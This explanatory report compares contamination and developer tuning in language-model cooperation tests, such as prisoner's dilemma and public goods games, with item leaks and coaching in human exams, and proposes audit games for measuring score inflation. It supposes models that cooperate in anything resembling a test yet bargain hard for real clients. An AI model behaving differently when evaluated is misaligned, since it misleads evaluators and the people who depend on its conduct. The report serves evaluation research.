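# Contamination and Developer Tuning in AI Cooperation Tests, Compared with Human Test Security

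## What a cooperation test measures and when its score is inflated

A cooperation test measures how often an AI model, usually a large language model, cooperates in a set of games or scenarios. Most of the games come from experimental economics, where researchers have long used them with human volunteers. Companies have begun to let these models negotiate, buy and share resources on people's behalf, sometimes dealing with another model. A test score is useful to these companies only to the extent that it predicts what a model will do in those situations.

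A score can also rise without any change in how the model behaves in real use. The games may have appeared in the model's training text, or the developer may have tuned the model to score well on the test. Schools have had a similar problem with examinations for decades, and much of the vocabulary for describing it comes from education.

### The games

The games are social dilemmas, in which each player gains by defecting (not cooperating), yet all do better if all cooperate. In the best known, the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language models, uses the following payoffs. The first number in each cell goes to the player whose choices form the rows.

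| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects earns 3 points instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defecting therefore always earns one more point, but if both players defect for this reason, each gets 1 point when they could have had 2. Cooperating lowers a player's own score by one point and raises the other player's by two.

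The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. In the version that *The Memory Curse* (2026) uses, each of three players has one point and either keeps it or contributes it to a pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.5 and split it equally among the three players. Each contributed point returns only half a point to the player who contributed it, but if all three contribute, each ends with 1.5 points.

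### How a model plays, and how its cooperation rate comes about

A model plays a game by answering written prompts. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including ten cooperation games. Each prompt gives the rules, with the payoffs in words and the number of rounds, then the history of both players' moves, and then asks for the next choice. After each round, software calculates the points, adds the round to the history and sends the prompt again. Most games last ten rounds. The options are labeled with neutral letters such as J and F. Affonso changes the letters and shuffles the order of the options between trials, because a model may favor a particular letter or the first option. The opponent is another model, a copy of the same model, or a fixed rule such as tit-for-tat,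 which cooperates at first and then repeats its opponent's last move.

Other researchers run the test differently. Tewolde and colleagues instruct the model to maximize its own total points and ask it for a probability for each action, and the software then draws the move from those probabilities. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, a small study of five open models, Gao and Raffo (2026) call the two options blue and yellow and never name the game. They discard any reply that isn't a single valid letter and ask again.

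The cooperation rate is then a simple fraction:

cooperation rate = cooperative decisions / all decisions

When a game has two options, there is little doubt about which one is cooperative, but when it has more, researchers have to decide which ones count as cooperation. In the traveler's dilemma, where each player names an amount from 2 to 5, *The Memory Curse* counts only 5, so a model that always named 4 would have a cooperation rate of zero.

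A cooperation score depends on the design of the test as well as on the model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of four models that cooperated between 69.0 and 71.5 percent of the time in Affonso's repeated games against opponents that followed fixed rules. When Tewolde and colleagues told the same model to maximize points in single-round games, it defected almost every time, as did every other recent model they tested. The opponent matters too. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8 percent of rounds after its opponent had cooperated and in 4.5 percent after its opponent had defected, so the same model would score far lower against an opponent that always defects. Test design affects people in much the same way. In the human experiment that Gao and Raffo use for comparison, volunteers cooperated 56.1 percent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 percent with changing ones. Two scores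 are therefore comparable only if the games, opponents and wording were the same.

### What training contributes

A developer builds a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, including any about game theory. In post-training, the developer shapes the model's behavior by showing it examples of good replies or by rewarding replies that a grader prefers. Along the way, the developer saves versions of the model, called checkpoints, and picks one for release.

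Affonso found that the 25 models played competition and coordination games similarly, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 percent. Affonso attributes the common competence to shared pretraining text and the differences in cooperation to each developer's post-training. This is plausible, but a comparison of finished models cannot identify the cause. The rates also changed greatly between generations. Among OpenAI's small models the rate fell from 50.3 percent (GPT-4o Mini) to 1.5 percent (GPT-5 Nano), and among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent. The game scores cannot show whether Google's models also became more cooperative by a similar amount when working for their users.

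### From games to real use

Most people who consult a score want to infer deployed behavior, meaning what the released model does in real use, outside any test. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, uses the term "target of inference" for what a user wants to know about, and points out that a test samples only a small part of it. Just as the target of a mathematics exam is a body of skill, the target of a cooperation test is the model's conduct when, for example, it shares a budget with other agents or bargains for a client.

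Some evidence suggests that the inference can work. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) had 41 open-weight models play six games, then had the same models work in teams to analyze data and write scientific reports on a shared budget. Models that put in more effort in a coordination game wrote more accurate reports, while models that drew more from a shared pool in a team production game did worse. These associations held after the researchers controlled for general ability. However, the tasks were simulations, and a good report is only indirect evidence of cooperation. Affonso lists transfer to natural-language dealings with real economic stakes among the things still to test.

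Using a test's scores to judge performance can also make the test less valid. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025), a handbook chapter on school testing, cites earlier work which found that evidence of a test's validity from low-stakes conditions is inadequate once schools are held accountable for the results. Koretz quotes E. F. Lindquist, an early developer of achievement tests, who wrote in 1951 that the widespread use of a test tends in itself to weaken its correlation with what it is meant to represent. If this carries over to AI models, a correlation such as the one Kumar and colleagues found may hold only until developers compete for high scores on the games.

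### Score inflation and transfer

Score inflation is the part of a score gain that occurs without a matching change in deployed behavior. A well-known case comes from Kentucky, which in the early 1990s began rewarding and sanctioning schools based on a new state test. Koretz recounts that fourth-grade reading scores on that test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years. They did not rise at all on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a low-stakes national test whose frameworks the state test had to follow. In mathematics, the gains after three years were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP. NAEP served as an audit test, which checks gains on one test against a second measure of the same trait that nobody has prepared for.

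For a cooperation test, three changes matter, each measured before and after the same training:

- dT is the change on known games.
- dF is the change on fresh games, which were neither published nor available to the developer before the test.
- dD is the change in deployed behavior.

Then

inflation = dT − dD

transfer = dF / dT (to fresh games) or dD / dT (to real use)

A transfer of 1 means the whole gain carried over, and 0 means none of it did. The ratio is only worth computing when dT is clearly different from zero, because otherwise it mostly reflects noise.

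Deployed behavior is hard to observe, so testers will often have dF and no dD. It helps to split the inflation in two:

dT − dD = (dT − dF) + (dF − dD)

The first bracket is the gain specific to the published games. The second is the gain that appears in games generally but not outside them. For example, a model might cooperate in anything that looks like a test, published or not, and still bargain as hard as before for a real client. Fresh games can expose only the first kind of gain, so a model that does equally well on old and new games may still have an inflated score.

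These subtractions make sense only if the three changes are on a common scale. Often the units differ. For example, dT may be in percentage points and dD in broken agreements per thousand negotiations. Even when both changes are in percentage points, subtracting one from the other can mislead. Ho (2007), in *Discrepancies Between Score Trends from NAEP and State Tests*, likens comparing percentage changes on two tests to comparing the heights of two children on pogo sticks. A percentage counts the cases beyond a threshold, so when the whole distribution shifts, the change in the percentage depends on how many cases were close to that threshold. Suppose a model's inclination to cooperate varies across situations along a bell curve, and the model cooperates whenever the inclination exceeds the temptation to defect. A shift of half a standard deviation then raises the cooperation rate from 50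 to 69 percent in a game of moderate temptation, and from 90 to 96 percent in a mild one. The model has changed by the same amount in both games, so subtracting 6 from 19 would give 13 points of inflation that do not exist.

The usual remedy is to express each change in standard deviations before subtracting. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) used this method to compare American state tests with NAEP between 2009 and 2024, and found that the state tests overstated the NAEP trend by about 0.05 standard deviations per two years. For AI models, a tester could take the standard deviation from a fixed group of reference models tested on all three measures. Ho prefers a statistic that does not depend on the scale, the probability that a randomly drawn later score exceeds a randomly drawn earlier one.

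A gap that remains after this conversion suggests inflation but doesn't prove it. The gap can also come from noise, which was considerable even in the school data, where reardon and colleagues put the reliability of two-year NAEP trends at 0.45, so less than half of the observed variation was real. The two tests may also measure somewhat different things. That seems a serious possibility for cooperation, since behavior in a game about a shared water supply and in a game about two prisoners may not depend on the same disposition.

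### Four cases

Setting aside partial changes, there are four possible outcomes when a developer changes a model.

| Score on known games | Deployed behavior | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Becomes more cooperative | A real gain, with no inflation if the two changes match |
| Rises | Stays the same | The whole gain is inflation |
| Stays the same | Becomes more cooperative | The test misses a real change |
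| Stays the same | Stays the same | The training had no effect on cooperation |

Training that makes a model more cooperative everywhere does not inflate its score, even if the developer set out to raise the score or used only games as training material. Koretz draws the same line for schools, where teachers under pressure may teach more, work harder or find better methods, and the resulting gains are meaningful. Scores become inflated when teachers focus on the parts of a subject that the test favors, or on incidental features such as the format of the questions. The developer's motive is therefore a poor guide to whether a score is inflated, which has to be judged from dD. Many real cases will fall between the first two rows, as Kentucky's mathematics scores did.

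A test can miss a real improvement when the score is already at its maximum. In Gao and Raffo's study, the model Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round, so training could not have raised its score. When a test misses an improvement this way, dT − dD is negative.

A score may be wrong even if it hasn't changed. If a model had already been exposed to the games before its first test, its starting score was wrong, and the definition of inflation misses that error because it covers only gains. Anyone judging a single reported score without an earlier one cannot calculate dT.

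### Two routes to an inflated score

Contamination means that a model's training data includes test items, close variants of them, or writing about them and their results. It can happen unintentionally because pretraining uses so much text. Developer tuning means training a model during post-training, or choosing among its checkpoints, so that it scores better on a known measure. A developer can do this without having seen the test items, by knowing roughly what the test rewards. Contamination and tuning can overlap, for example when a developer trains on published transcripts of the games.

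Contamination and developer tuning work differently for a cooperation test than for an exam. Examiners keep the right answers to an exam secret, and a leak gives them away. A prisoner's dilemma prompt has no secret answer to leak because it contains all the payoffs, and which choice is better depends on the player's assigned goal. Under Tewolde and colleagues' instruction to maximize one's own points, defecting in a single round is correct. But anyone who reads the payoffs can guess which choice a cooperation test counts in the model's favor, and picking it takes no skill, unlike passing an algebra exam. Keeping the items secret therefore protects a cooperation test less than it protects an exam.

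Contamination can mainly help a model recognize the situation, which does not necessarily raise its score. Tewolde and colleagues described the game without naming it and labeled the options A0 and A1. A Gemini 3 Flash model still identified it as "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma", worked out that defecting was dominant, and gave cooperation a probability of zero.

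## How human tests guard against leaks and coaching

Organizations that run high-stakes exams assume that some questions will leak and that most candidates will prepare. They keep the questions secret, limit the damage when one leaks, and look for signs of cheating afterward. Preparation is harder to handle than theft, because much of it is legitimate and some of it makes candidates better at what the test is meant to measure.

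### Keeping questions secret and limiting their use

Testing specialists call exam questions "items" and use the term "item preknowledge" when a candidate has access to them before the exam. *Summary of Literature Review of Item Exposure, Test Security, and Forensics* (Waugh, Walion and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US Air Force, lists the ways this can happen. Item writers or testing staff may disclose questions, someone may steal the files, earlier candidates may tell later ones what they remember, and sellers of stolen content may pay people to take an exam and memorize the questions.

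How much a leak matters depends on its accuracy. Toton and Maynes (2019), in *Detecting Examinees With Pre-knowledge in Experimental Data*, describe an earlier experiment in which ten people knew they would have to write down a test's content for the next participant. Together they recalled only seven items specifically and correctly, and studying such notes did not significantly raise anyone's score. But when people posted content from the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school, average scores in several countries rose by 50 to 100 points on sections scored from 200 to 800.

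The usual first defense is to write far more items than one test needs. Waugh and colleagues collected rules of thumb that the pool should hold at least twice as many items as the test, even for a small exam that runs one day a year. The pool should hold eight to ten times as many for an adaptive test, in which software chooses each item based on the candidate's performance so far.

Simple arithmetic shows what a larger pool achieves. If each test contains n items drawn at random from a pool of N, two candidates will on average share a fraction n/N of their items. Someone who memorizes a whole 50-item test can then give a friend 25 of the friend's 50 items if the pool holds 100, but only 5 if it holds 500. However, leaks add up. After k people have each memorized a whole test, the expected share of the pool that has leaked is

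1 − (1 − n/N)^k

With 500 items in the pool, one thief exposes 10 percent of it and ten thieves expose about 65 percent. A large pool delays exposure, so the organization still has to keep writing new items.

Adaptive software that always picked the most informative item would use some items constantly and others hardly ever, so testing programs add a rule to make exposure more even. Waugh and colleagues also describe giving items "vacations", when they appear in no test, and reshuffling the pool at unpredictable times. Some programs divide a large pool into sections so that a single breach exposes only one of them.

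Using several versions of a test, called forms, makes stolen material less useful. Even putting the same items in a different order defeats a simple list of answers. A computer can also assemble a separate form of equal difficulty for every candidate. It can produce clones of an item by changing the numbers or wording without changing the skill it measures, which works better for arithmetic than for reading comprehension. In another format, the computer shows the answer options one at a time and stops as soon as the candidate makes a mistake or accepts the right option. Many candidates then never see the whole item, which also means the same item may be harder for one person than for another.

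People who write or review test items usually have to sign an agreement in which they promise not to discuss the content, declare that they have no conflict of interest, and agree not to take the exam themselves for 18 months. The testing organization tells candidates that the content is under copyright and that sharing it has legal consequences. It also watches websites where candidates are likely to trade questions, and keeps a letter ready to send to any site that publishes too much.

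Supervision guards against cheating during the exam. In the United States, NCME's *Testing and Data Integrity in the Administration of Statewide Student Assessment Programs* (2012), guidance from a professional association for educational measurement, recommends assigned seats, restrictions on phones, trained supervisors who stay for the whole session, and a narrow testing window. It also advises against letting teachers test their own students unless necessary. These measures can prevent copying but do little about item preknowledge, because supervisors can't tell which candidates memorized the questions beforehand.

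The Los Angeles Sheriff's Department moved its promotion test to a stand-alone server that only the test developers could reach. According to Waugh and colleagues, the mean score then fell by 1.5 to 2.0 standard deviations and stayed there. Before the change, one or two candidates often came close to a perfect score, and afterward nobody scored above the low 90s. If leaks explain the whole drop, the old scores mostly reflected access to the test. But this is one department's before-and-after account, and the department also introduced other controls.

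Agreements and other precautions can also fail. The fire department in Jefferson County, Alabama, discovered that a small group of the experts who helped with its promotion exam were leaking content despite its security measures. Scores declined there too after the department switched to experts from other states, asked them about their ties to local firefighters, and stopped telling local departments that a new test was being prepared.

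### Detecting item preknowledge

A candidate who has already seen some of the items should do better on those than on the others, and answer them faster. To detect this, testers first divide the test into suspect items, which may have leaked, and secure items, which almost certainly haven't, for instance because they are new. They then compare each candidate's results on the two sets, which largely removes the effect of ability, since a strong candidate should do well on both.

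Many exams already include secure items, because organizations try out new items on real candidates without counting them toward the score. Waugh and colleagues describe how to use these trial items to detect leaks. Analysts first flag the candidates who did much better on the established items than on the trial items, then compare how difficult each item was for flagged and unflagged candidates. An item that was unusually easy for the flagged group has probably leaked.

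Response times can add a good deal of information. The method that Toton and Maynes propose has five steps:

1. Find a comparison group that cannot have seen the items. In practice, this could be the people who took the exam on its first day.
2. Convert every response time to its logarithm, because a few very slow answers would otherwise distort the averages.
3. For each item, calculate the mean and standard deviation of the log times in the comparison group, separately for right and wrong answers.
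4. Express each candidate's time on each item as a distance from that mean.
5. Let a clustering program sort the candidates into groups with similar patterns.

The distance in step 4 is

z = (candidate's log time − comparison mean) / comparison standard deviation

where the comparison figures come from people who did equally well on the item. On one item in the experiment described below, comparison participants who answered correctly had a mean log time of 3.96, or about 52 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.51. A correct answer after 12 seconds has a log time of 2.48 and therefore a z of −2.9. Only about 5 percent of ordinary answers should lie more than 1.96 from zero in either direction. Step 3 separates right from wrong answers because people who guess are also fast, but they are usually wrong.

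Toton and Maynes tested the method on 93 undergraduates, whom they randomly assigned to three groups. All of them took a retired 25-item GRE mathematics test on a computer. Before the test, 30 students spent up to 20 minutes studying 12 of the items, another 30 studied the same 12 with the correct answers circled, and 33 saw none of the items.

| Group | Correct, 12 disclosed items | Correct, 13 other items | Seconds per disclosed item | Seconds per other item |
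|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw nothing | 7.7 | 6.9 | 77 | 98 |
| Saw items | 8.6 | 7.1 | 33 | 104 |
| Saw items and answers | 11.3 | 7.4 | 20 | 124 |

Students who had seen the items without the answers gained less than one point on them, a difference that could be due to chance in groups of this size. But they answered those items in less than half the time. Response times can therefore reveal preknowledge that has hardly affected the score.

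The clustering program correctly sorted 68 of the 70 participants with complete data, including all 24 who had seen no items in advance and 44 of the 46 who had. When it sorted items instead of people, it got 24 of 25 right. The researchers expected about 720 suspiciously fast answers. They found more than 500 when they compared response times with those of students who had seen no items, but fewer than 70 when they compared them with those of all participants, because most participants had seen items in advance and their fast answers lowered the average time.

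These conditions were much easier than those of a real exam. About 65 percent of the participants had preknowledge, and a clustering program set to form two groups will do so even if nobody has cheated. False alarms are also a bigger problem when cheating is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidates have preknowledge, and a method flags 19 of them but also 5 percent of the rest. It would then flag 49 honest candidates along with the 19 cheats. Finding no false alarms among 24 students does not rule out an error rate of 5 percent. Toton and Maynes also both worked for Caveon, which sells this kind of analysis.

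Results from real exams have been less clear. Waugh and colleagues report that when researchers applied two response-time models with the same criterion, one flagged too many candidates and the other too few. Two other models agreed only modestly with a licensing company's own findings about who had cheated and which items had leaked. Waugh and colleagues recommend using response times only alongside other methods. Researchers disagree on whether statistics alone can prove that an individual cheated. Organizations typically ask a flagged candidate to take a new version of the test under closer supervision.

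Some organizations deliberately list wrong answers for a few items in the answer key. A strong candidate who gives exactly those wrong answers has probably used a stolen key. This method catches cheating only if the key itself leaks, and a candidate who knows the subject well may notice the errors and ignore them.

Testing organizations retire items that have leaked. A common warning sign is a rise in the share of candidates who answer an item correctly, which analysts track as a moving average over a fixed number of recent candidates. This method assumes that candidates are about as able as before. If people who fail can retake the test, the mix of candidates changes over time, and the method can flag items that haven't leaked. The threshold for retiring an item also depends on the cost of replacing it.

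### How much practice and coaching raise scores

Coaching is preparation aimed at raising a score on a particular test. Its effect is hard to measure in real exams because candidates choose whether to get it. Those who do may be more anxious, more motivated or richer than those who don't, or may have just failed the exam.

People improve when they retake a test, even without coaching. *Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) combined 107 samples totaling 134,436 people and found an average gain of 0.26 standard deviations on tests of cognitive ability. The gain was larger when people received coaching or took the same form again. A later meta-analysis of 122 studies (Scharfen, 2018) found no further improvement after the third attempt.

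The same meta-analysis by Hausknecht and colleagues contains two very different figures for coaching. Coached groups gained 0.64 standard deviations between tests, but Buyse (2011), in the thesis chapter *A Closer Look at the Effects of Commercial Test Coaching*, points out that this figure includes the effect of practice and mixes laboratory studies with real exams. The estimated effect of the coaching itself was only 0.06 for a program of average length and a real exam that used a different form the second time. An older meta-analysis of the SAT, the American college entrance test, found similar effects of 0.09 on the verbal part and 0.16 on mathematics.

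Situational judgment tests seem to be easier to coach. Such a test describes a situation, often a difficult conversation, and asks which of several responses is best. Like a cooperation test, it scores a choice of conduct. A candidate who knows what the scorers value can often work out the favored answer. Lievens, Buyse and colleagues (2012) estimated the effect of coaching at about 0.5 standard deviations in *The effects of coaching on situational judgment tests in high-stakes selection*.

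In a chapter that is apparently an earlier version of the same study, Buyse explains how the researchers arrived at this. They studied 894 candidates for medical and dental school in Belgium who failed the entrance exam in July and retook it in August. Between the two exams, 218 of them paid for coaching on the situational judgment test. The coached group scored 0.29 standard deviations below the others in July and 0.30 above them in August, a relative gain of 0.59. The researchers then matched coached candidates with uncoached ones who had been about equally likely to seek coaching, based on their schooling, family background and other preparation. This reduced the estimate to between 0.50 and 0.53.

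Without the July scores, the researchers would have seen only the August difference and put the effect at about 0.3. Matching on background did not make up for the missing first score. But the July scores also introduce an error, because people who do unusually badly on one day tend to do better the next time, with or without coaching. Since two forms of this test correlated at 0.66, this could account for roughly a tenth of a standard deviation of the coached group's gain, which still leaves a substantial effect.

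The type of test explains only part of the gap between 0.5 and the 0.06 from the meta-analysis. Using the same method, Buyse also found effects of 0.45 on a test of scientific knowledge and 0.34 on a test of cognitive ability. People who pay for a course after just failing may work unusually hard, so the results may not apply to candidates in general.

Laboratory experiments avoid self-selection, although participants have less reason to try hard. In one experiment that Buyse describes, a ten-minute explanation of the dimensions to be scored on a situational judgment test raised scores by 0.34 standard deviations. In another, coaching raised scores by 0.24 standard deviations on one such test but did not raise them on a second. Knowing the scoring criteria can therefore raise scores substantially, even for people who haven't seen any items, but the effect depends on the test.

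A gain of half a standard deviation matters most near a cutoff. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that 20 percent of uncoached candidates pass an exam, which puts the passing mark 0.84 standard deviations above the average. With a gain of 0.5 from coaching, candidates pass if they would otherwise have scored at least 0.34 above the average, so a randomly chosen candidate's chance of passing rises from 20 to 37 percent. A gain of 0.26, the average effect of retaking a cognitive test, would raise it to 28 percent, and a gain of 0.06 to 22 percent.

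If the number of places is fixed, a candidate who gets in because of coaching takes a place from someone else. Suppose coaching raises scores by half a standard deviation, half of the candidates receive it, and the exam admits the top 20 percent. The admission mark rises, and about 27 percent of the coached candidates get in, compared with 13 percent of the others. If everyone receives equally effective coaching, the average score is half a standard deviation higher than it was without coaching, but each group's chance of admission returns to 20 percent.

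### Building the skill or only lifting the score

Whether coaching makes a test score misleading depends on why the score rose. *Effects of Organizationally Endorsed Coaching on Performance and Validity* (Stemig, Sackett and Lievens, 2015) uses psychologist Samuel Messick's 1981 distinction between three effects of coaching. Coaching may raise a score without changing the skill, which makes the score less accurate. It may help someone who would otherwise have scored below their true level because of nerves or an unfamiliar format, which makes the score more accurate. Or it may improve the skill itself, in which case the higher score is correct.

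The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which three American professional associations publish jointly, make a similar distinction. They define coaching as planned, short-term instruction meant mainly to raise test scores, which normally excludes activities that resemble regular teaching. A publisher who claims that coaching hardly affects a test must document how much scores change with it. The *Standards* also ask test users to protect test materials at all times and to remove opportunities to obtain a score by fraud. NCME takes a similar position on classroom teaching. It lists drilling students on live test items, instead of working on the underlying learning standards, among the practices that can artificially inflate scores. On this view, a practice booklet with sample items is acceptable as long as everyone can get it and none of its items appear on the test.

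Stemig and colleagues studied this kind of open preparation for the same Belgian exam. In 2008, the test developers offered a free booklet with about ten practice items and answers, and the medical schools held free information sessions. Among 1,085 people taking the exam for the first time, 69 percent completed the booklet's exercises and 41 percent attended a session. Those who attended a session scored 0.51 standard deviations higher on the situational judgment test than those who did not, and those who did the exercises scored 0.39 higher. Adjusting for school grades and parents' education reduced these differences only slightly, to 0.46 and 0.37. Candidates with a paid tutor scored 0.19 lower than those without one, so the free preparation was at least no worse than paid tutoring. However, candidates were not randomly assigned to any of these forms of preparation, and keen candidates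 may both attend sessions and score well.

The researchers also checked whether the test still predicted later performance. They compared the scores of 154 students who got into medical school with their later grades in courses on communication and interpersonal skills. The correlation was 0.169, and 0.153 after they controlled for coaching. They concluded that coaching had not reduced how well the test predicted performance. With only 154 students, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.32, so the study would not have detected a moderate drop. It also had no comparison group from a year without coaching.

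There is a more general reason not to take a stable correlation as evidence that scores are free of inflation. If everyone gains the same amount, the correlation does not change at all. Even if only half of the candidates gain 0.5 standard deviations, and they gain it regardless of their skill, the variance of the scores grows by just 6 percent. The correlation shrinks by a factor of

1 / √1.0625 = 0.97

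which would turn 0.169 into 0.164. The test would still rank people almost as well as before, while the coached half scored half a standard deviation too high. A correlation can help an admissions office that wants to rank its applicants. Anyone who compares scores with a fixed standard, or with last year's, needs to know whether the skill has risen too.

Stemig and colleagues found little evidence that coaching improved interpersonal skill. Only the students who had done the booklet exercises had significantly better grades, and the researchers suspect that these students were simply more conscientious. But students who had attended an information session also had grades about a third of a standard deviation higher, other things being equal, and this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The study is too small to rule out that the preparation improved the skill.

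### Schools that teach to a known test

In all these cases, the person who prepares also takes the test. Under school accountability, however, a state judges teachers and principals by their students' scores, and the teachers decide what the students practice. A child may not know that a lesson was designed around the exam.

Methods of raising scores range from ordinary teaching to fraud. NCME's list of threats includes keeping weaker students away from the test to raise the average and changing answers afterward. More commonly, teachers break no rules but learn what to expect, because state tests tend to resemble those of previous years even though the new questions are secret. If questions about area always involve rectangles, for example, a teacher can spend less time on triangles without lowering scores.

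Researchers therefore check state results against an audit test. In an extreme case, Kentucky's reading scores rose sharply on the state test but not at all on the national one. Texas's gains in the 1990s were partly real. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) found that the state's fourth graders improved more in mathematics on the national assessment than children in the rest of the country did, though their gains on the state test were larger still. Eighth graders showed no such advantage on the national test. The gap between white students and students of color was shrinking rapidly on the state test but growing slightly on the national one, so a state that relied on its own test would have concluded that its policy was closing the gap.

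More recent discrepancies are much smaller. The average difference that reardon, Ho and Min found was about 0.05 standard deviations per two years, a fifteenth of Kentucky's in reading. It would still add up to a quarter of a standard deviation over a decade. Kentucky shows how large the discrepancy can get, but it is a poor guide to the usual size because extreme cases attract researchers.

Richard Phelps, a longtime critic of this research, doubts that low-stakes tests can serve as a benchmark. *The Source of Lake Wobegon* (2005) revisits a scandal of the late 1980s, when nearly every American state was found to be reporting scores above the national average. Phelps blames lax security rather than the pressure on schools that many researchers blamed, and argues that security was often worst on tests with no stakes, because nobody had much reason to control how they were given. Students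 may also not try on a test that doesn't count. On this view, a gap between high-stakes and low-stakes scores may be due more to faults in the low-stakes audit test than to score inflation.

Low effort is a weakness, but it can explain a difference in trends only if it changes over time. If students make the same half-hearted effort every time, their scores are too low by a similar amount and the trend is about right. To account for Kentucky's reading scores, effort on the national test would have had to collapse just as students were learning to read much better, which seems unlikely. The objection is stronger for small gaps in a single state. For two-year national trends, reardon and colleagues report a reliability of 0.45, so a state's departure from the average trend should be discounted by more than half.

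Koretz has developed a method that gets around the problem of effort by placing the audit items inside the main test. These items cover the same curriculum but avoid the features that have become predictable. In the example above, they would ask about the area of a triangle. Students answer them on the same day as the familiar items and with the same stakes, so a lack of effort should affect both kinds equally.

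New items may simply be harder, so the comparison also needs students whose teachers have not prepared them for the test. Suppose that such students answer 60 percent of the familiar items and 55 percent of the planted ones correctly. At a school under pressure, the figures are 75 and 58 percent. The estimated inflation is then

(75 − 58) − (60 − 55) = 12 percentage points

of the school's 15-point lead on the familiar items. The remaining 3 points also appear on the planted items, which suggests a real advantage. As with any percentages, the subtraction is only approximate unless the two sets of items are similar in difficulty.

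Planted items reveal score inflation only from the features that the designers thought to change. If the planted and familiar items still share a predictable feature, the estimate of inflation will be too low. Planted items also stop being useful once teachers have seen them, so the designers have to write new ones. The same design would suit a cooperation test for AI models, with new games mixed in among the published ones.

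## How published games change a model's cooperation score

Mixing new games with published ones reveals an inflated score only if the model answers the two kinds differently. It may well, because many textbooks, lecture notes and research papers describe the prisoner's dilemma, and much of that writing probably ends up in pretraining text. A model can learn four things from it: the wording of a particular game, the structure that stays the same when the game is reworded, published findings on how people and programs play, and how researchers score answers. Each can raise or lower the model's cooperation rate in tests without changing its behavior in deployment.

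### The wording of a game

A prompt's wording can affect cooperation more than the payoffs do. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four open models play 50-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves and changed the prompt step by step. The original prompt named the game, called the options Cooperate and Defect, and stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium, the outcome from which neither player gains by switching alone. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which the first player cooperated.

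| Prompt | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game named, equilibrium stated | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Equilibrium no longer stated | 3 | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| Game no longer named | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Payoffs rescaled as well | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Options called Circle and Square | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |

The three larger models cooperated almost all the time when the options had their usual names, and about half the time or less when the labels were neutral. On six newly generated dilemmas with the neutral labels, their cooperation rates ranged from 0 to 39 percent. Options in real negotiations are rarely labeled "Cooperate", so a perfect score on the original prompt is weak evidence of how these models would bargain. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) also reports that cooperation changed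 when the same payoffs were given a standard, moralized or risk-focused framing.

The effect of the labels has limits. The models in the table answered immediately. When the larger ones instead reasoned step by step about the original prompt, their average cooperation rates fell below 25 percent. The Circle and Square results also varied widely between the few runs of each model.

The word "cooperate" has favorable associations in ordinary writing too, so a model's preference for it isn't necessarily contamination. Better evidence comes from the small Llama model, which defected in 98 percent of rounds when the prompt named the game but cooperated about half the time when the same payoffs appeared as an unnamed task. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that it defected because it recognized the famous game rather than working through the payoffs. If so, exposure to the published game lowered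 its cooperation score.

### The structure under any wording

Relabeling a game doesn't help if a model has learned the game's structure. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, identified an unnamed prisoner's dilemma from its payoffs alone. Such a model may give the textbook answer to every disguised version of a game but behave differently when it negotiates a delivery date by email, where nobody lists the payoffs.

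Some models are much worse at solving games than their results on famous games suggest. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied zero-sum games, in which one player wins what the other loses. These games involve no cooperation, so the results concern ability. The model Qwen3.5-9B answered named textbook games perfectly. On randomly generated, unnamed games with two options per player, it came close to the solution in only 34 percent, even when the researchers counted the best of four attempts. A simple rule, choosing the option with the best worst case, solved 72 percent of these games, so they were not especially hard. Showing the model three solved examples lowered its score to 10 percent.

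After the researchers trained the model on freshly generated games with two or three options per player, however, it solved all the two-option games and 61 percent of games with five options, a size it had never trained on. A model can therefore learn structure that carries over to unfamiliar games. If the same is true of social dilemmas, using a fresh game protects against memorized wording much better than against learned structure.

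A tester can check whether a model attends to the payoffs by adding a harmony game, in which cooperating earns more points whatever the other player does. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that models without step-by-step reasoning cooperated only about 60 percent of the time in the harmony game, although any player who worked from the payoffs would have cooperated every time. These models had adjusted their play in the prisoner's dilemma to the opponent's reputation, strategy and emotions. A 60 percent rate in a real dilemma could therefore come from habit or wording and have little to do with a willingness to give up points.

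### Published findings and scoring rules

Pretraining text also includes results from behavioral economics papers, such as how often volunteers cooperate, how much they contribute to a public pool and which strategies win tournaments. A model that has learned these figures may reproduce them when it is given a similar experiment. In that case, its cooperation rate describes the volunteers in the literature and is not evidence of how the model acts for a client.

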